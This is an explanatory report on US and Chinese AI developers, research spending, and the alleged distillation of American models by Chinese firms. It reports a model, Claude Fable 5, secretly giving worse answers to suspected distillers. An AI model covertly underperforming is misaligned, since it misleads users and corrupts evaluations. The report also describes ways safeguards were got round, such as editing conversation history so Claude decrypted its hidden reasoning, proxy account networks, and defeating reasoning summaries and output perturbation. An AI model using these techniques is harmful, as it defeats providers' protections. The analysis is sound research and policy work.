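# US and Chinese frontier AI developers, and who benefits from American AI research spending

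## The claim that American spending subsidises Chinese AI

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the world's frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind such models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). American companies spend far more than Chinese ones, yet the best Chinese models follow the best American ones within months. Some American developers and officials attribute this short lag to leakage, meaning any transfer of capability from its developer to a rival that the developer did not agree to or was not fully paid for. On their account, Chinese competitors get a good part of the benefit of research that American investors pay for.

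The strongest published version of the claim is in *2028*, a policy paper released on 14 May 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have the talent but lack compute, the chips and running time needed to train and serve models, and that they make up the shortfall in two ways. They use American chips that US law bars from sale to China, by smuggling them in or renting time on them in data centres abroad. They also open thousands of fraudulent accounts on American models, collect the answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Of the two, Anthropic describes distillation as the subsidy. It writes that the practice lets Chinese developers "free-ride on decades of foundational research" and yields "near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost, subsidized by the United States".

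Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the same paper asks the government for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. But people outside the industry make the argument too. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, argue that an American developer has to earn back billions in training costs from its customers, while a rival that has skipped part of the research can sell a similar model for very little or give it away. They also concede that how much capability passes by distillation is "unclear and disputed". Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the distillation campaigns are serious and the US should prevent them, but that they "do not fully explain" Chinese developers' achievements.

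### The companies and how they earn money

The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend mainly on selling access to their models. People pay for subscriptions, and businesses pay by use through an API, which lets programs send requests to a model that stays on its owner's servers. OpenAI also began showing advertisements in February 2026, and by November it was earning most of its revenue from businesses, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

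OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), and Landymore puts its operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the same quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The two revenue figures are not quite comparable. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's finances, OpenAI counts only its own share of sales made through cloud platforms, while Anthropic counts the full price.

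Epoch AI counts six Chinese companies among the most notable. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot. The other four are younger and smaller: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), MiniMax and Z.ai (or Zhipu AI). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Subscriptions and API fees also matter less to Chinese companies than to American ones. According to Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money*, Chinese vendors make their money from cloud platforms, project contracts and the sale of computing time, and use free or cheap access to attract customers.

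That way of earning money partly explains why most leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* explains that the developer gives the model away, software and users accumulate around it, and the developer then charges for integration and support. A company with a cloud business, such as Alibaba, can also rent out the machines that run the model. Free release also suits a developer that is behind, because few customers will pay a premium for the second-best model but many cost-conscious ones will use a good model that is free. Chan told the committee that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen. A developer short of chips probably also benefits when other people run its model on theirs.

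OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite incentive, because the model is their product and publishing the weights of their best one would give it to every competitor. The national pattern has exceptions on both sides, though. Meta pioneered open-weight release, and both OpenAI and Google publish smaller open models alongside the ones they sell. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves. The newsletter writer aiproem reports in *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* that the head of Alibaba's Qwen team left after a clash with the chief executive, who wanted to push harder to make money. Moonshot, by contrast, announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to release its weights within days.

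Open weights complicate the subsidy claim. If American research does end up in a Chinese open-weight model, it becomes available to everyone, including American businesses.

### What the spending figures count

The figures used to contrast American and Chinese spending usually come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The report puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. For generative AI alone, the figures are $163.6 billion and $1.5 billion, or about 110 to 1.

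"Private investment" here means financing deals, such as venture capital and private equity, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It counts money raised in a year, whether or not the companies have spent it, and includes makers of robots and coding tools as well as developers of frontier models.

The Stanford comparison omits state funding, which matters more in China. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest state money for strategic aims, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. In 2025 Beijing announced a further $138 billion fund for AI and other advanced technologies. The comparison also omits what companies spend from their own funds. According to figures Chan gave Congress, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years. That is nearly $18 billion a year from one company, more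 than the comparison's total for China. Chinese AI engineers are also paid far less than is normal in America, about $57,000 a year according to Fortune (2026), so a given sum buys more research in China.

None of this closes the gap. The guidance funds average under $8 billion a year, and the American total omits what Google, Microsoft and Meta spend on AI from their own cash, which is much more than Alibaba spends. But the 23 to 1 ratio compares deals, and the ratio of research effort is surely smaller.

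The American money is also overwhelmingly private. Federal contracts and grants for AI totalled about $20.4 billion over the twelve years from 2013 to 2024, according to the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. One year of private investment is fourteen times that. So if the United States is subsidising anyone, the money comes mainly from the shareholders and customers of a few companies, and only to a small extent from taxpayers.

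The largest figures are for planned spending on data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft intend to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to the count Chan used. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts their first-quarter spending at $156.1 billion and projects $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion for 2027. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure.

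This is a poor measure of research and development. Some of the money pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). More important, much of the capacity is not used for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Even that share includes compute used to answer customers' requests. In addition, a rival that copies a model does not acquire the data centre where it was trained, and still needs its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build.

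Spending on research compute is a closer measure of what a rival could copy. In early 2026, Wildeford and Bearman used Epoch AI's data to estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic had together spent $18 billion on it since 2024. That excludes salaries, data and everything Google spends. The figure is also dated, because budgets have grown quickly. OpenAI committed to roughly $50 billion of compute for 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the first nine months of the year was $18.8 billion, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Those two totals mix research with serving customers, and neither company publishes a clean split. Still, they suggest that the research at stake costs tens of billions of dollars a year, not the hundreds of billions in headlines, which are mostly for other things.

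Epoch AI, working partly from MiniMax's and Z.ai's filings for their Hong Kong listings, finds that final training runs make up a minority of research compute. Much of the rest goes on experiments, including ones that fail. A developer that can see what worked for others can skip some of these experiments, even if it never uses a rival's model.

Less data is available on research compute in China. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. But MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups, and Alibaba and ByteDance have far more money to spend.

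### Four premises

Put as an argument for government action, the subsidy claim needs four premises:

1. American spending creates the capability in question.
2. A material share of that capability reaches Chinese rivals without full payment.
3. This harms the companies that paid for it, or the United States as a country.
4. Government can stop it at an acceptable cost.

Each of these premises can be true while another is false. American companies may have been first to a capability that Chinese engineers then reached mostly by their own work, in which case the second premise fails. Much of the capability might pass to Chinese companies without leaving the United States worse off, if American businesses gain more from cheap Chinese models than American developers lose. And even if the harm is real, there may be no remedy whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Evidence that a Chinese company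 ran a large distillation campaign bears on the second premise but gives little support to the other three.

### What "subsidy" runs together

A subsidy ordinarily means money that someone, usually a government, decides to give. Nobody in Washington or San Francisco decided to fund DeepSeek, so the word is a metaphor here, and it covers four different kinds of dealings.

One is theft, as when someone breaks into a developer's systems and takes model weights or a trade secret. The owner receives nothing, and the law is clear. Anthropic's paper puts distillation in this class by calling it "systematic industrial espionage". But it also suggests that Congress clarify that such distillation is illegal, which would hardly be necessary if it were clearly theft under existing law. Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions on the companies responsible, acknowledge that treating distillation as trade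 secret theft would be a novel reading of the statute they have in mind.

Distillation through a commercial account looks more like a breach of contract. The customer, or a reseller acting for the customer, buys answers from the model and uses them for a purpose that the terms of service forbid. The developer may well receive its usual price for each answer, but not what it would have charged for the right to train a competitor, a right it may not be willing to sell at all. If there is a subsidy, it is the difference between those two prices, which can't be observed because the right has no market price.

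Leakage as defined above also includes knowledge that Americans choose to publish, because rivals pay nothing for it. American researchers publish papers, and Meta released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to use. Chinese developers publish technical reports too, and American researchers recognise real innovations in them, as Chan told the committee.

Chinese developers also get American technology through sales at full price. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, whose owners charge rent. Anthropic counts this as a loophole, since export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. Even smuggled chips have usually been sold first. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with violating export law by diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.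 Because the American sellers were paid, the objection that such deals strengthen a rival has to rest on national security rather than free-riding.

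## How one model is trained on another's outputs

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. A large model is accurate but expensive to run, so its developer uses the outputs of this "teacher" to train a smaller "student" that costs less to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post accusing three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, describes this in-house use as legitimate and routine. A rival can also distill a model it does not own, but it has much less access to the teacher than the owner does, which limits what it can copy.

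### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The name and the standard form come from three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their starting point is that a network gives more than one answer. It computes a score z for every possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

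T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose three candidate answers have scores of 6, 2 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 98.0, 1.8 and 0.2 per cent, and at T = 4 they are 63, 23 and 14 per cent. The order is the same, but at the higher temperature the smaller probabilities are large enough for the student to learn how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. That ranking contains much of what the teacher has learned. For example, one handwritten 2 looks slightly like a 3 and another slightly like a 7, and the small probabilities the teacher gives to 3 and 7 reflect the difference.

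Training then reduces a loss with two parts:

L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, q at T = 1) + λ · T² · CE(p at T, q at T)

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's and y for the correct answer. CE(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when q equals p. The first part trains the student to give the correct answer, the second trains it to match the teacher, and λ sets the balance between them. Softening the targets scales the second part's corrections by roughly 1/T², so the factor T² is included to offset this.

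On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors and a large one made 67. When researchers also trained the small network to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they adjusted one setting, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, although its only information about 3s came from the small probabilities that the large network had assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

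### Training on text alone

A language model does the same thing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A developer distilling its own model can record all of these probabilities, but a customer generally can't. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) explains that a commercial API hides them, along with the training data and the model's design. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) found no evidence that the Chinese companies accused of distillation had obtained such probabilities.

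An outsider therefore trains the student on the teacher's text, as if a person had written it:

L = −Σₙ log q(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer. At each position the student now gets one token drawn from the teacher's distribution, and learns nothing directly about the alternatives. Over enough samples of the same prompt the average of this loss equals the cross-entropy with the teacher's full distribution at T = 1. So training on text aims at the same target with more noise, and needs more examples to reach it. It does have one practical advantage. Matching probabilities requires a teacher and student with compatible vocabularies, while any model can train on any text.

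Training starts with choosing prompts, because the student model improves mainly on the kinds of task they cover. Gudibande and colleagues, who were trying to imitate ChatGPT with open models, built two datasets. For one narrow skill, answering factual questions from Wikipedia, they took ten examples and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 more like them. For broad imitation, they gathered conversations that users had posted online, including about 50,000 from one sharing site, so they did not need to query the API. A company that wants its model to learn a particular skill writes prompts around that skill. Anthropic describes receiving variations on a single data-analysis prompt tens of thousands of times.

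The developer then collects the teacher's answers and filters them. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, developers usually keep only the correct ones, according to *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026). For open conversation, they remove duplicates and text in the wrong language.

Next, the developer fine-tunes a base model by continuing its training on the teacher's answers. The base model has already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Gudibande and colleagues made one pass through their data and computed the loss only on ChatGPT's words, not on the users' questions.

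Imitation models need careful testing because people can overrate them. When these researchers showed raters pairs of answers without naming the source, the raters judged about 70 per cent of the imitation model's answers equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models trained on broad conversation did no better than before that training, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy, and the raters often missed their mistakes. More imitation data barely helped, while a larger base model helped a great deal.

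That result shaped opinion about distillation for some time, but it dates from 2023. The student models had between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, and the ChatGPT conversations contained only finished answers, without the reasoning that newer models write out. Even then, the student in the narrow experiment quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on the factual questions it was trained on.

### Reasoning traces, grading and the student's own attempts

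Distillers now value a teacher's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working it writes before answering, more than its answers. The answer to a hard problem gives a student model little to imitate without the steps that led to it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes several ways to elicit reasoning. A distiller can ask the model to show its working, criticise a draft argument, or explain how it marks other models' answers. Honest customers do these things too, which is why the brief calls detection a significant technical challenge.

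A teacher model can also help by grading a student model's attempts instead of supplying text to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can grade arithmetic or working code, and a strong model can grade work that a program can't, such as an essay or a research plan. Anthropic reports that one of the campaigns it detected used Claude in this way. Sokhansanj counts such grading as distillation in today's broader sense, but *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate way to exploit a rival's model. Any total for "distillation" therefore depends partly on whether it includes grading.

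Training on a teacher's text also leaves a gap. The teacher rarely makes the student's mistakes, so the student never practises recovering from them, and in use one early slip can take it somewhere that no training example covered. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the attempt and the teacher score it, a contrast that *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) draws with training on a fixed set of teacher answers. In the form given by *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the loss is the average, over questions and student attempts, of

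(1/N) Σᵢ D(pᵢ, qᵢ)

N is the length of the attempt. At each position i, pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far. D measures how far apart the two are. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for the whole attempt. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the method works less well when an attempt drifts far from anything the teacher would have written, because the teacher's probabilities are then a poor guide.

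Someone using a closed model as the teacher usually can't do on-policy distillation in this strict sense. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that in practice the teacher needs to supply probabilities only for the tokens that the student rates most likely, but an API that returns only text doesn't supply even those. The method suits a developer that owns the teacher or has downloaded an open-weight one. With a closed teacher, the nearest substitute is to ask it for grades or written criticism.

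### What passes well and what passes badly

A model trained on another's outputs readily picks up its reasoning habits. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, on 40,000 chemistry traces from Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3. Before training, Qwen3-8B backtracked in every trace, about 12 times per thousand tokens, while only 10.6 per cent of the Kimi traces contained any backtracking. After training, Qwen3-8B backtracked in 12.6 per cent of its traces, and its rate per thousand tokens was close to the low rate in the Kimi traces.

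A trace can be useful even when its conclusion is wrong. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that students trained on traces with incorrect final answers remained competitive with students trained on correct ones, across four student architectures and more than one teacher. If the student learns a way of working and few facts, filtering out wrong answers matters less than one would think.

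A distilled model's reasoning can also be worse than it looks. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited a model distilled for medical questions that had become better at choosing the right answer, so a benchmark that marks only final answers would have shown only improvement. The researchers had the original model's steps rewritten as fluent prose and the distilled model's as an outline, so that polish would not sway the AI model judging them. The judge found errors in 47.7 per cent of the distilled model's steps and 26.1 per cent of the original's.

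A model trained on another's outputs picks up the other model's habits more readily than its knowledge. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) reports that a small Google model covered 45.2 per cent of the points on a checklist about French cooking technique before training and 37.9 per cent after, although the training examples contained the right answers. Training probably reinforced the style because it was the same in every example, while the facts differed.

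In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) report a controlled experiment in which they trained students of 1 billion parameters from teachers of 1, 7 and 13 billion. When a student was trained from scratch, moderate distillation improved both its reasoning and its recall of facts. When a student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, a further 60 billion tokens with distillation still improved its reasoning, but left its recall of facts worse than ordinary training on the same text did.

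The researchers attribute this to the teacher's confidence. Teachers give sharp probabilities for the next step of a calculation and vague ones for an obscure name or date. A student first learns the facts its teacher is confident about. When the facts were divided into fifths by the teacher's confidence, the student knew 67 per cent of the 'most confident' fifth by the end of pretraining and 5 per cent of the 'least confident' fifth. The researchers recovered most of the lost recall by applying distillation only to tokens where the teacher was confident and using the original text elsewhere. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, reasoning scores were then 71 per cent higher than after ordinary training, and recall was only one point lower. This method requires the teacher's probabilities, which an API customer doesn't have.

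The kind of teacher also matters. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), two students of under a billion parameters learned to summarise and label articles, one from a reasoning model and the other from an ordinary model of the same size. The reasoning model's student scored 76.2 per cent on three checks of summary quality, compared with 57.0 per cent for the other student. However, its summaries were no more faithful to the articles, and the two students differed little in labelling.

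### How far a student can go

The largest controlled study of distillation in pretraining comes mainly from Apple. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss (its error in predicting held-out text) to within about 1 per cent:

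L_S = L_T + (1 / L_T^c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, and L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training. N_S is the student's size and D_S is the number of tokens it is distilled on. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, which brings its loss closer to the teacher's. The middle factor depends on how much better a learner the teacher is than the student. It produces what researchers call the capacity gap, where improving the teacher beyond some point makes the student worse because the student can no longer reproduce what the teacher does, so a small model can't become a frontier model through distillation, however good its teacher is.

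The study also compares distillation with ordinary training when both use the same resources. Given enough data and compute, ordinary training always matches distillation. Distillation is more efficient only if the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer that would have to train a teacher just to produce one student does better to train the student directly.

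An unauthorised distiller is in the favourable position because someone else has paid for the teacher. This is the strongest technical argument for calling distillation a subsidy. But Apple's student models were trained on the teacher's full probabilities at every token. The formula also predicts skill at continuing ordinary text, which is only a rough guide to skill at mathematics or coding. Someone collecting only text through an API will probably do less well than the formula predicts.

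Most of the experiments above end with distillation, but developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics, using the same questions for both and a 14-billion-parameter teacher for most students. In almost every case, reinforcement learning alone produced a better student than distillation alone. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone. The researchers think this is because distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve at least once in many tries, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes reliable.

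*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS that favours sanctions, had cautioned that a teacher's outputs do not always improve a student and that distillation might not help reinforcement learning. The Oxford-led experiments suggest that it can help, but only for mathematics and for students of up to 3 billion parameters, the largest the team had the resources to put through both stages. They also indicate that the distiller still has much work to do, because reinforcement learning is the most compute-intensive part of training after pretraining.

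### What the answers cost

Collecting the answers is cheap. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, but it did not publish their length or the price paid. If each answer ran to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens and the customer paid $15 per million output tokens, the answers would total 16 to 80 billion tokens and cost about $240,000 to $1.2 million. On the same assumptions, the smallest of the three campaigns, with 150,000 exchanges, would have cost between $2,250 and $11,250.

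This is the price of the teacher's words and nothing else. It leaves out:

- **Prompts.** Customers pay for input too, and an AI agent working through a long task may send its whole history again at every step. With 10,000 input tokens per exchange at $3 per million, both further assumptions, prompts would add $480,000.
- **Filtering.** If the distiller throws away half the answers, each usable one costs twice as much, and checking them takes compute and sometimes people.
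- **The student's own pretraining.** Even the 1-billion-parameter student in He and colleagues' experiment started from 4 trillion tokens. The teacher's 16 to 80 billion would be 0.4 to 2 per cent of that.
- **Reinforcement learning, staff and failed runs.** Some batches of answers won't help, and the developer finds out only after training on them.

The distiller saves the cost of whatever data collection and experiments the answers replace. That might be a great deal for a skill like operating software tools and close to nothing for general knowledge. Several million dollars spent on tokens would still be tiny beside American research budgets of tens of billions a year, but that comparison can easily mislead because the price of the tokens doesn't indicate how much the distiller saves.

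### Defences and their cost to honest customers

The most common defence is to hide the model's reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return the full answer with only a summary of the reasoning, which makes it harder for customers to see why a model went wrong. Anthropic has extended this to the remarks a model makes between steps of a task. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, a smaller model replaces remarks of 50 to 500 tokens with shorter paraphrases. Anthropic tested the combined defences by fine-tuning base models on the resulting transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the benefit of this training for coding and cybersecurity, but the results for biology were mixed. The company described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypassing.

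Even that may be an overstatement, because the tests ended before any reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues used a weak model to expand summaries into approximate traces, then trained students on those. In a test with open models, these students did worse right after distillation than students trained on the full traces, but the difference almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. The result was similar with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The students were small models doing mathematics, and the team didn't attack the companies' best models, but there is no obvious reason a larger student would need the exact wording.

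Some users have obtained the hidden reasoning itself. Claude's API returns it encrypted, and the customer's program sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue. By changing earlier parts of the conversation, a user could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the notice announcing its countermeasure, calls such editing a common technique in large-scale distillation. This makes Sokhansanj's July 2026 statement that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning out of date.

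Under preserved thinking, the API checks that encrypted reasoning is sent back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. On the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers every API account. On four slightly older models, it covers accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On most of these models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse it. This makes it harder to move harvested conversations to another account after Anthropic bans the original.

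The check can break honest developers' programs, because many of them shorten old messages to save money, insert reminders or change the available tools halfway through a task. Developers can rewrite their software to use replacements that Anthropic provides, or have the API drop the affected reasoning. Anthropic warns that dropping it can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which the customer pays for.

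Developers monitor for distillation by looking for patterns across many requests, because a single request for a worked proof looks the same from a student and from a distiller. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to find patterns such as thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts, and it shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers. Distillers respond by spreading their traffic over many accounts and resellers and mixing it with ordinary requests. Javaheri and colleagues judge from the published reports that monitoring mostly identifies campaigns after the fact. Monitoring also involves stricter identity checks and keeping customers' data for longer. Anthropic is moving towards 30-day retention on its most capable models, chiefly to detect cyberattacks and weapons work, to the disadvantage of customers who had arranged for it to keep no data.

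A developer can also alter its model's outputs to make them less useful for training other models. Javaheri and colleagues tested one method, antidistillation sampling, at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the first two sets of altered answers did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. The third set did lasting damage to the student's performance, but mainly because the teacher had become so bad. Even a 10 per cent loss in the teacher's performance would probably drive paying customers away.

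When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave worse answers only to suspected distillers, without telling them, according to the news programme AI in 15 (2026), which drew on the model's technical documentation. Researchers objected that undisclosed changes could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work. Anthropic apologised within days and switched to openly answering such requests with an older model, according to goargulaainews.web.app (2026). This lets honest customers know when they are wrongly suspected, but it also alerts distillers that they are under suspicion.

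Watermarks are meant to help a developer prove later where a text came from. The developer nudges the model's choice of words into a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a program can detect. A slight nudge has little effect on customers. But rephrasing often destroys the pattern, and a distiller has good reason to rephrase anyway, to put answers from different sources into one style.

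Refusing whole subjects is more effective. Fable 5 does not answer many cybersecurity questions, and this reportedly stopped a rival from collecting training data on the subject. But legitimate security researchers can't get those answers either. A developer can accept that in a few dangerous fields, but not in coding or mathematics, which its customers pay for and distillers most want.

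## The evidence that Chinese developers trained on American models

Only the company that runs a closed model can see who sends it requests. Most accusations of unauthorised distillation therefore come from American developers, who compete with the companies they accuse, and from officials who get at least some of their information from those developers. A smaller body of evidence comes from China, mainly papers in which Chinese researchers describe using American models. A few outsiders have also tested the Chinese models.

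### What American developers have reported

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025 and repeated the accusation in a memo to the House of Representatives' China committee on 12 February 2026. Anthropic published its first figures eleven days later, and its disclosures now make up most of the public record.

In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its reply. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies broke its rules by using the model, whatever they did with the answers.

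Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure they used, and that other American firms had sometimes seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, before the company had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

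The requests also suggest training. Accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out reasoning that might have produced them. They also asked it to grade answers against a marking scheme. Few ordinary customers need either in bulk. But Anthropic published no logs or account details, and the one prompt it printed is an approximation, so outsiders can't check the attribution. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

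*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the accusation in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic called the alleged extraction the largest known attack of its kind on the company. The letter was dated 10 June and described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

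*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, combines the February and June figures into a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. The figures for individual companies add up to 45.35 million exchanges. SCSP's total is lower because Anthropic rounded its February total down. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts and that they cover different periods. The counts were already out of date when SCSP published them in October.

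A month earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave much larger counts for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
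| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The new Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added together. Anthropic gave no counts for the other two companies, MiniMax and SenseTime.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days, presented Claude's replies as Kimi's, and kept at least some of them for training. Both companies also got Claude to decrypt its hidden reasoning by sending the encrypted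 text back in a new session.

The other companies collected their data differently. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations and coding sessions through Claude to produce training data. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that resell access to Claude. MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax built it to harvest conversations.

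A provider can normally see a customer's requests but not what the customer does with the answers. Anthropic could probably see more of what SenseTime and Zhipu were doing because both also used Claude as an engineering assistant. SenseTime had it write the distillation pipeline and monitor training runs, and Zhipu used it to score and filter training data. Anthropic therefore probably had fairly direct evidence of training at both companies, though it published little of it.

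Each company's share of the totals is less certain. Chinese developers often reach Claude through commercial proxy services, and Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba was using also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Anthropic also says these proxy services open accounts with stolen credit cards and use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. In those cases, distillation involves fraud as well as a breach of contract, and the people whose cards and keys were stolen bear some of the cost.

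### The joint advisory of September 2026

The fullest official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew.

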